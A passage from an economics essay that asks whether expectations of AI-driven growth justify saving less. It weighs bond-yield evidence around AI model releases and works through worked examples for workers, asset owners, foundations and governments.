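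Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields, because people save more as a precaution. In this model, it would lower long-term yields more than short-term ones, because uncertainty about the growth rate accumulates over time. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

The totals are implausible. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so someone who expected 2 percent in November 2022 would now expect about 0.5 percent. On the alternative reading, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start out believing that the yearly chance was at least 2.93 percent, or 59 percent over 30 years, and then grow steadily less worried or hopeful while AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations, in which yields can fall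 while expected growth rises.

### Gains that go to other people

In Caleb Maresca's model, excerpted by Marginal Revolution, AI speeds up growth but lowers the safe interest rate. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Those who hold safe bonds receive little of this wealth, and their labour may lose value, so AI could make them poorer even as the economy grows richer.

Suppose workers consume 60 of an economy's 100 units and owners consume 40. Over the next ten years, owners' consumption grows by 10 percent a year and workers' consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year. Total consumption then rises to 158 units, or by 4.7 percent a year. With η at 1.5 and δ at 1 percent, workers would accept a safe bond that lost 0.5 percent a year, while owners would require a return of 16 percent. If workers buy the bonds, yields fall even though everyone correctly expects a boom.

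The owners would push this low rate back up by borrowing from the workers unless something, possibly risk, stopped them. In Maresca's model, shares earn so much more than safe assets that people would borrow heavily to buy them unless they feared large losses or could not get the loans. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond investment company PIMCO, suggests a related cause, which is that households that fear losing their jobs to AI may save more and put the money into safe assets.

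Both ideas fit the difference between open and closed models, if investors think closed models concentrate the gains. They fit the size of the falls in yields less well. Maresca's model predicts only a small fall even when AI spreads quickly, but the estimated falls for 30 releases add up to nearly 3 percentage points. Small changes in assumptions can also reverse the predicted direction. The earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (Maresca, 2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push interest rates up well before it arrives.

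In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, Caballero (2025) presents a model in which saving by the rich lowers interest rates. Workers spend their wages, while owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. In the long run, the interest rate is δ/(1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth and θ is how strongly they want to be wealthy. If δ is 4 percent and θW is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If the owners' wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.3 percent.

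But the lower rate comes only at the end. While companies are building the new machines, their demand for funds pushes the rate up. Caballero's model therefore fits the rise in real yields since 2022 better than it fits the falls around releases. If good news about AI meant an investment boom followed by a glut of saving, short-term real yields should rise and only distant ones should fall. But around the 17 releases that moved forecasts to earlier dates, short-term TIPS yields fell the most.

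### Safer government debt

Lenders to a government also consider how easily it can repay them. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post, Kung, Paron and the finance economist Hanno Lustig argue that faster growth makes US debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They cite official budget estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than expected for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security.

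They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, then about $32 trillion. If markets fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 0.7 points (the post also gives 1.01 points for the same case). In an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over the fifteen days around each release. Using the 0.7-point estimate, that fall would imply that investors raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 points per release. Falling yields therefore indicate slightly better news about growth under one model and considerably worse news under the other.

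The effect may be much smaller than this. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, consider two extra points of growth, twenty times the increase in Kung and Paron's calculation. They estimate that this would reduce US government debt in 30 years' time by about 45 percent relative to the size of the economy, but that the lower risk of default would reduce yields by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Kung and Paron's effect is at least 35 times as large per point of growth. Their figure also includes lower expected inflation and other changes in what investors demand, but these would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

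Market prices also offer little support for the idea that AI will improve the US government's finances. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so they should get cheaper when the government's finances improve. Andrews and Farboodi found that five-year swaps on US debt mostly moved around AI news as they did on random dates. If good AI news had made only government debt safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, but it did not. This test is less conclusive because the news could have made companies safer too. Kung and Paron add that Congress might give away the extra revenue from AI, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

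New goods could also reconcile lower yields with faster growth, as Decker suggested. But yields would fall only if investors expected so many new goods that an extra dollar would be worth more in the future than it would have been without AI, and nobody has measured whether they do.

None of these mechanisms explains why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was consistently above 95 percent by late 2023 and could hardly rise further.

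### What companies seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from investment instead of bond prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. For this investment to break even, the companies' profits must grow to match it, and productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7.

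In the model, this is one boom, and more may follow. AI adds between 5 and 58 percent to total output by 2030, depending on how many do. After that, the chance of another boom is about 4 percent a year, which makes expected long-run growth about 7 percent.

The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The table shows the model's results once AI dominates the economy, with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1.

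| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI booms | Extra return on shares without AI | Extra return on shares with AI booms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

For these interest rates, Wachter and Wachter use a smaller boom, which would nearly double consumption. A 4 percent chance of this boom each year adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected growth. If that growth were certain, it would raise the safe rate by the same amount under the Ramsey rule with η at 1. But most years have no boom, and risk-averse investors value a safe bond mainly for its payoff in those years. The more risk-averse they are, the less the chance of a boom affects the bond's price. If this model is right, investors could have changed their growth forecasts dramatically with little effect on real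 yields.

The 7 percent figure is inferred from the companies' spending and assumes they are spending the right amount. They could be too optimistic or spending to keep up with competitors. Bond investors may also disagree with them.

### Why real yields rose anyway

Yields can fall around AI releases and still rise over several years if other forces push them up by more. PIMCO estimates that AI release days lowered yields by roughly one percentage point in total, and that without those days yields would have risen by two points over its sample. Andrews and Farboodi's estimated falls add up to nearly 3 points, so other forces would have had to raise long-term real yields by about 4 points to produce the actual increase of just over 1. That seems too much, so either some of the effect disappears after six weeks or the estimated effect of each release is too large.

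Borrowing for data centres, by contrast, pushes yields up. By June 2026, US government bond yields were higher than at the start of the year, and Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes this partly to that borrowing. When companies sell more bonds, they have to offer higher yields to find enough buyers, and the government has to compete with them.

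Firms in the industries that supply the AI boom have also sought more credit. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, studied lending by large US banks from early 2023. Credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for these firms than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though their interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. If banks had simply become more willing to lend to these firms, the rates should have fallen.

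Analysts disagree about how much AI companies' borrowing affects government bond yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) explains that the effect is strongest when investors regard AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for government bonds. Since late 2025, the gap between many of these companies' bond yields and government yields has widened, which suggests that investors see the two as less close substitutes than before. PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* calls the role of AI debt overstated and attributes the rise in long-term yields mainly to changing expectations about Federal Reserve policy.

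US private investment has also stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), although the five largest builders of data centres may account for about 20 percent of it by 2027. Home building has declined, partly because interest rates were already high and perhaps because data centres compete with it for money and materials. If rates fell and home building recovered, home and data-centre building together would push rates back up.

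The Minneapolis Fed also cites spending by people whose shares have gained value. They save less because they feel richer, which raises interest rates even if bond investors expect no boom. This effect would reverse if share prices fell. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the bank, adds that technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption, so growth in that sector may affect interest rates less than the same growth elsewhere.

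Government debt is another cause of higher yields. Under the official projections that Kung and Paron use, it will rise from 100 percent of annual output to 172 percent by 2055. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, finds that investors now pay less for the safety of US government bonds than they used to, and that they sell these bonds on bad news about the budget. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* notes that uncertainty about government policy also adds to the return investors demand. Yields that rise for these reasons compensate investors for risk, and do not show whether people expect to be richer.

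Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, estimates that without new forces such as AI, the long-run safe real rate in advanced economies would be about 0.6 percent, with a range of 0 to 1.2 percent. An AI growth boom would gradually add about one percentage point over several years. Lasting fear of inflation would add about the same amount, but much faster. Rachel thinks perhaps half of the jump in yields after the pandemic was a correction from levels that had been too low. On these estimates, either AI or fear of inflation could explain a large part of the remaining rise.

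### Do high real rates mean that growth is coming?

Stephen Miran argued in the *Financial Times* that high real rates reflect rapid growth to come, a claim Econbrowser disputed in September 2026. He had earlier argued that an AI productivity boom would reduce inflation and so justify lower interest rates immediately. Krugman criticises him, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, for that earlier argument in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*. Miran's two positions are hard to combine. Lower interest rates would encourage people who already expect to be richer to spend even more, before there is anything extra to buy. Inflation rises first for a similar reason in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, where firms invest in a new technology before it makes them more productive. US productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their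 workers and machines, has grown by 1.16 percent a year since early 2023, barely more than its ten-year average of 1.11 percent.

The historical data weaken Miran's claim about growth but do not refute it. The falls in yields around model releases are more direct evidence against it. But the last release Andrews and Farboodi studied was in December 2025, so their study cannot show how investors responded to the much stronger models of 2026.

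Even if Miran is right, the growth that investors expect is limited. Suppose they gave AI no weight in 2022, but now see some chance that their own consumption will immediately start growing by 10 percent a year for a decade, and otherwise expect 2 percent. If AI caused the whole 1.35-point rise in the ten-year yield, they would see a 23 percent chance of the boom with η at 1, or 16 percent with η at 2. If AI caused only 0.3 points of the rise, the chance would be about 5 percent with η at 1. A 50 percent chance would have raised the yield by 3.2 points with η at 1, so something else would have had to lower it by nearly 2 points.

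Precautionary saving or safer government debt could have held yields down somewhat, so yields cannot give a firm upper limit on the growth that investors expect. They are even less informative about a boom that benefits people other than bondholders, as in Maresca's model. A real yield of about 3 percent is much stronger evidence that bondholders do not expect 10 percent growth in their own consumption.

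## For whom does the argument hold: workers, owners, foundations or governments?

Average growth is a reason to save less only if it reaches the person who will spend the savings. Bondholders and many other people may receive little of the growth that AI brings. Baumol's objection that saving takes from the poor to give to the rich does not apply to someone who will be poorer later than now.

Suppose ten people each consume 100 units today. In twenty years, eight of them consume 50 each and the other two consume 1,300 each, so average consumption has tripled to 300. The table uses an η of 1.5 and no pure time preference.

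| | Consumption in 20 years | Value of one more unit then, in today's units | Yearly return needed to justify saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 50 | 2.83 | −5.1% |
| Someone at the average | 300 | 0.19 | 8.6% |
| Each of the two | 1,300 | 0.02 | 21.2% |

If $1,000 earns 3 percent a year after inflation, it grows to $1,806 in 20 years. That sum is worth the same as $5,108 today to one of the eight, $348 to someone with average consumption, and $39 to one of the two. Nobody in this economy consumes the average. Without interest, a unit saved now and given to one of the ten at random would be worth 2.27 of today's units, about twelve times its value to someone with average consumption.

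People who live on wages could realistically see their consumption halved. In Fernández-Villaverde's simulations, households without assets lose roughly that much. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, workers' share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of automation once automation goes far enough. But total wages can still rise. They would double, for example, if output rose twentyfold while workers' share fell from 60 to 6 percent.

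Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation raises household consumption in the long run if productivity gains are large and many households own part of the profits. It lowers consumption if low-skilled workers lose much of their paid work and struggle to retrain, old equipment becomes obsolete, and a few people own the profits. Using US data on AI adoption, investment, wages and share ownership, Bayraktar places the current economy near the boundary between the two cases, though only roughly, because several of the model's key numbers are assumptions. A more reliable result is that wealth partly protects low-skilled households, since some of the income they lose in wages to automation comes back to them as returns on their assets.

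### Should workers stop saving for retirement?

In January 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said on the podcast *Moonshots* that people should not "worry about squirreling money away for retirement". He said saving would not matter in 10 or 20 years if any of the things discussed on the show came true, including robots outnumbering people and a "universal high income" that would let everyone have whatever they want (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. In July Musk told *The Economist* that money itself would be irrelevant by 2036 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

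Musk's condition is too weak because robots could outnumber people while the robots' owners kept the income. When the hosts asked how a universal high income would work, Musk said he had not figured it out. His best guess was that prices would fall because output would grow faster than the money supply.

Falling prices help people only if they have money to spend. If a worker's wage falls by 80 percent and prices fall by 60 percent, the wage buys half as much, but each dollar of savings buys 2.5 times as much. With η at 1.5, a dollar kept in cash would then be worth about seven of today's dollars to that worker. So even if Musk is right about prices, this worker has a strong reason to save.

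The investor Vinod Khosla replied that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits". As Lichtenberg reports, Khosla thinks AI could produce enough for everyone to live comfortably, but also warns of lower wages, lost jobs and a small elite that takes most of the gains. Existing public pensions would not spread those gains automatically. In the United States, the first Social Security payment depends on past wages, and later payments rise only with prices. Economic growth therefore doesn't raise the payments of people who have already retired, and people who spend years out of work get smaller pensions.

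The columnist Allison Schrager, in a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives, does not expect wages to fall and argues that people should save even in optimistic scenarios. If AI cures cancer, they will live longer and need money for more years, and they will probably still want human carers, whose wages may rise. For example, if someone saves for a 20-year retirement but lives for 30, their savings provide a third less each year (ignoring interest). With η at 1.5 and no other income, an extra dollar would be worth 84 percent more to them than if they had lived for the 20 years they planned.

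Schrager mainly argues that saving protects people against uncertainty about the future. Suppose a worker's savings can earn 3 percent a year after inflation for 20 years, and the worker considers three possible futures.

- In a world of abundance like Musk's, $1,000 saved today is worth nothing, because the worker already has everything.
- If the worker's consumption grows by 2 percent a year, it is worth $997, so saving almost breaks even.
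- If the worker's consumption halves, it is worth $5,108.

Saving more is then worthwhile if the chance that consumption halves is at least about a quarter of the chance of abundance. For someone who sees a 40 percent chance of abundance, a 10 percent chance that their consumption will halve is enough reason to keep saving. Musk's advice makes sense only for workers who are confident they will receive the abundance, which requires much more than confidence in the technology.

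These figures are for a small change to an existing saving plan. Saving nothing at all is riskier, because wages end at retirement with or without AI. If a public pension covers only 40 percent of a worker's present consumption, an extra dollar in retirement is worth about four dollars today.

### A race to own the machines

Savings may also determine who receives the income from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which transformative AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives. Their former wages then go to the households that control the AI. Each household's share of AI labour is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is its wealth on that day, K is average wealth, and λ measures how strongly wealth affects the share. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. A household with 10 percent more wealth than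 average gets 10 percent more AI labour than an average household if λ is 1, and 21 percent more if λ is 2.

In Maresca's model, households do not know when AI will arrive. They hold one of two sets of beliefs, based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra or from Metaculus. Maresca assumes that growth will jump from 1.8 to 30 percent a year when AI arrives. The table shows real interest rates in the model's first year.

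| Beliefs | One-year rate, λ = 0 | One-year rate, λ = 1 | 30-year rate, λ = 0 | 30-year rate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

When λ is 0, households expect to be rich whatever they do, so they run down their capital, with negative saving rates for the first 5 to 12 years. When λ is 1, they save about 80 percent of output at first. Interest rates are high even though so much saving would normally lower them, because in this model only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Households will therefore lend only at a rate that makes up for owning less capital.

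All households in the model start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none gains a larger share than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all could agree to save less.

Maresca calls the predicted saving rates extreme. They depend heavily on η, which is 1 in the model. At that value, a household that consumes 1 percent more gains the same well-being however rich it is, so a larger share of AI labour stays equally valuable as the economy grows. With Maresca's discounting, a permanently larger share is worth about 99 times the gain from one year of it. If η were 1.5 and growth were 30 percent, the household would soon be too rich to gain much from extra income. A permanently larger share would then be worth only about 7 times the one-year gain, so the race would probably be much weaker.

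A second objection is that saving also pays for research and data centres, which could make transformative AI arrive sooner. The model treats the arrival dates as fixed, although Maresca acknowledges that they probably depend on investment. If 30 percent growth began a year earlier, consumption would be about 28 percent higher in every later year. If households brought AI forward by a year by cutting their consumption from 75 to 20 percent of output for one year, they would make up the lost well-being after five or six years of faster growth, assuming η is 1. The race could then benefit everyone, at least if AI is safe and its gains reach the people who saved.

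Thirty-year real yields were 2.75 percent in March 2026, far below the model's 12 percent, so there is little sign that most investors have joined such a race. An individual household that expects wealth to matter as Maresca describes could still have a reason to save more. This incentive is weaker for poor households if λ is above 1. With λ at 2, an extra dollar of capital brings a household with a tenth of average wealth only a tenth as much AI labour as it brings an average household.

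### What worried workers expect to do

Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have two reasons to save more: to replace lost wages and to own a share of the AI that replaces them. But in the Boston Fed's survey, they were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year. The estimate adjusts for income, age and other differences, including whether their saving rate had recently fallen. Among all workers, the share expecting to save less rose from 11 percent in December 2024 to 21 percent a year later.

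The researchers suggest that worried workers may have been short of money, which is plausible because people can save for a bad time only if they have money to spare before it comes. Someone who expects to lose their job within months may also correctly predict that they will save less next year, because they will have less income. In the 2025 survey, 35 percent of workers who could afford less than the year before expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11 percent of those who could still afford the same things.

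The Boston Fed defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest. A worker who responded to AI by moving money from a savings account into shares would therefore seem to be saving less. The survey is also small, with about 1,300 household heads in each monthly panel, and only about a tenth of workers said they feared losing their own job to AI. The survey provides no evidence that worried workers expect to share in AI's wealth and are spending it early.

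### When someone expects more growth than the market

People who own shares, businesses or property are more likely to benefit from AI-driven growth. An owner can decide whether to save more by comparing the return the Ramsey rule requires, given their own expected consumption growth, with the rates at which they can lend and borrow.

With η at 1.5 and no pure time preference, a safe return of 2.95 percent justifies saving only if the owner's consumption will grow by less than about 2 percent a year. If the owner can borrow at 7 percent after inflation, borrowing to consume more is worthwhile only if consumption will grow by more than about 4.6 percent a year. If consumption growth will be between about 2 and 4.6 percent, the owner should neither buy safe bonds nor borrow.

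This test does not require market prices to be wrong. Bond yields may be low because other people fear losing their jobs, as in Maresca's 2026 model, and an owner who expects to do well can reasonably borrow from those people. But if the owner thinks investors have underestimated the chance of a boom, changing investments may be better than consuming much more.

Suppose an investor consumes 100 units now and will later consume 300 if there is a boom and 100 if there is not. She thinks a boom is 50 percent likely. Other investors have the same prospects but think a boom is 10 percent likely. With η at 1.5 and no pure time preference, market prices follow from the other investors' beliefs.

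- A contract that pays $1 only in a boom costs about 2 cents, because a boom is unlikely and everyone would already be rich.
- A contract that pays $1 only if there is no boom costs 90 cents.
- A safe bond that pays $1 either way costs 92 cents.

The safe bond is worth only 60 cents to her, so she should sell any she owns, or borrow. But the first dollar she spends on boom contracts is worth five dollars of present consumption to her, because she thinks a boom is five times as likely as market prices imply. The table shows her best plans.

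| | Consumption now | Later, if there is a boom | Later, if there is no boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Borrowing only | 114 | 284 | 84 |
| Trading both contracts | 110 | 966 | 74 |

She should consume more now whether or not she can bet on the boom, but the increase should be smaller if she can. If she is wrong about the boom, she will be a quarter poorer later than if she had done nothing. Shares in AI companies and bets against long-term bonds are only rough substitutes for contracts on the boom itself. Someone who works for an AI company and already owns its shares should be especially cautious about buying more, because their income also depends on the boom.

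The owners who save the most may also end up with most of the wealth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that full automation will probably cause ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors far richer than everyone else. Someone who cares about their family's rank or power therefore has a reason to save. For a utilitarian, this inequality mostly means that the savings will go to people who hardly need them.

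### Should foundations borrow?

A foundation should apply the test to the people it helps, because their marginal utility determines how much good its money does. If its investments earn 6 percent a year after inflation, it should give more now if their consumption will grow by more than about 4 percent a year (with η at 1.5 and no pure time preference). If AI enriches the foundation but leaves these people as poor as before, it has good reason to invest and give later. This assumes that a dollar can do equally useful things at either date, which is doubtful for work such as preventing an AI disaster.

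Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested in 2023 that philanthropists who expected transformative AI soon could borrow while real interest rates were low. If the philanthropists were right about AI, they would repay the loans when money was much less valuable.

If a foundation borrows $10 million for 20 years at 4 percent after inflation and gives it away, it will have to repay $21.9 million that it could otherwise have given to similar people. How much good that later giving would have done, compared with giving today, depends on what happens to those people.

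- If their consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the repayment costs as much as $1.3 million today.
- If it grows by 2 percent a year, the repayment costs as much as $12.1 million.
- If it halves, the repayment costs as much as $62 million.

If only the first two outcomes are possible, borrowing is worthwhile when the chance of the boom exceeds 19 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance that consumption halves raises that threshold to 42 percent. A foundation that expects AI to make most people rich should therefore not borrow much unless it is fairly confident that its beneficiaries will be among them.

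Lenders will also limit how much a foundation can borrow, but many foundations don't need to borrow. A foundation with $100 million in bonds can sell some of them, which is usually cheaper than taking out a loan. If it borrows while keeping its money in AI shares, it is betting that the shares will earn more than the interest on the loan. The loan may also come due too early. If the boom starts in twelve years, a foundation with a ten-year loan would need a new one before then, and investors may already expect the boom and charge more interest.

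### Should governments borrow against AI growth?

A government can borrow for longer and at lower interest rates than a household, and it can tax whoever becomes rich. But it also has to consider how much everyone else saves. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine four scenarios for the United States over 30 years. Official projections, which don't include the additional growth in these scenarios, show federal debt rising from 101 to 175 percent of yearly output.

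| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Output after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% of output |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
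| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Musk told the *Moonshots* hosts that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots, but even with the growth in these scenarios, its debt would still rise relative to output in every one. Growth as fast as he expects would help much more.

The improvement in the first scenario is 39 percent of output, and about 30 points of it come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions fall behind wages, for example, and fewer people qualify for help with medical costs. Congress has generally kept revenue and much of its spending roughly stable as a share of output. If it did so again, at least part of the improvement might disappear. A government that borrowed against the projected improvement and later restored this spending would have committed the same savings to both.

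In the fourth scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the second but does not lower debt any further, because the government taxes income from capital at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues assume 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for the overall income of the richest fifth. If capital income were taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would fall to about 81 percent of output, below its present level. A government that expects AI to make owners rich therefore cannot count on much more revenue unless it taxes them effectively.

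Dynan and colleagues also conclude that Ramsey's approach gives no ready guidance on government deficits. Suppose that expected growth lowers the best national saving rate from 20 to 17 percent of income. If households have already cut their saving by four points, the government should save one point more. If they have cut it by only one point, the government could save two points less. But both answers hold only if the country was saving the right amount before. If it was saving only 15 percent, it should still save more.

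Even the first scenario gives only a modest reason to consume more now. With η at 1.5, 16 percent more output after 30 years lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption by about 20 percent. In the other three scenarios, people outside the richest fifth receive none of the extra income, so it does not lower their marginal utility.

Faster growth would strengthen the case for government borrowing, but it would also raise the cost of new debt. Suppose output grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years, making the economy 6.7 times as large. If the government borrows a dollar for the whole period at 3 percent, it will repay $1.81, which such an economy could easily afford. If it instead has to renew the loan every year at the 15.4 percent that the Ramsey rule implies, it will owe $17.45. Borrowing against a boom is therefore cheap only if lenders lock in a low rate for many years before they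 start to expect the boom.

Helping people who are poor now does not require the country to save less. With η at 1.5, a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes a quarter of the average as to someone who consumes the average. A government can fund this help by taxing rich people today, and if they pay by consuming less, national saving stays the same. This case for redistribution would hold even if AI had no effect on growth.

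If the government borrows for these payments instead, the result depends on who repays the debt. In the example of the ten people, a dollar of tax in 20 years hurts each of the two rich people as much as losing 2 cents today, but hurts each of the other eight as much as losing $2.83 today. Borrowing to help the poor now and repaying with a tax on AI profits could therefore do a great deal of good, but repaying with a tax on wages could harm the families the borrowing was meant to help.

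Direct payments large enough to replace wages would be expensive at today's level of output. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about 17 percent of current output, but would be about 6 percent if output tripled. They also suggest that a government could buy a small amount of shares now through a public fund, and more if capital's share of income rises. Waiting until AI's effects are clear could make this harder, because owners of capital would have more wealth and political influence by then.

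A public fund would give people without savings a claim on future profits, and so a reason to consume more now. In Maresca's model, dividing AI labour equally changes initial saving rates from about 80 percent to below zero, even though households expect the same growth.
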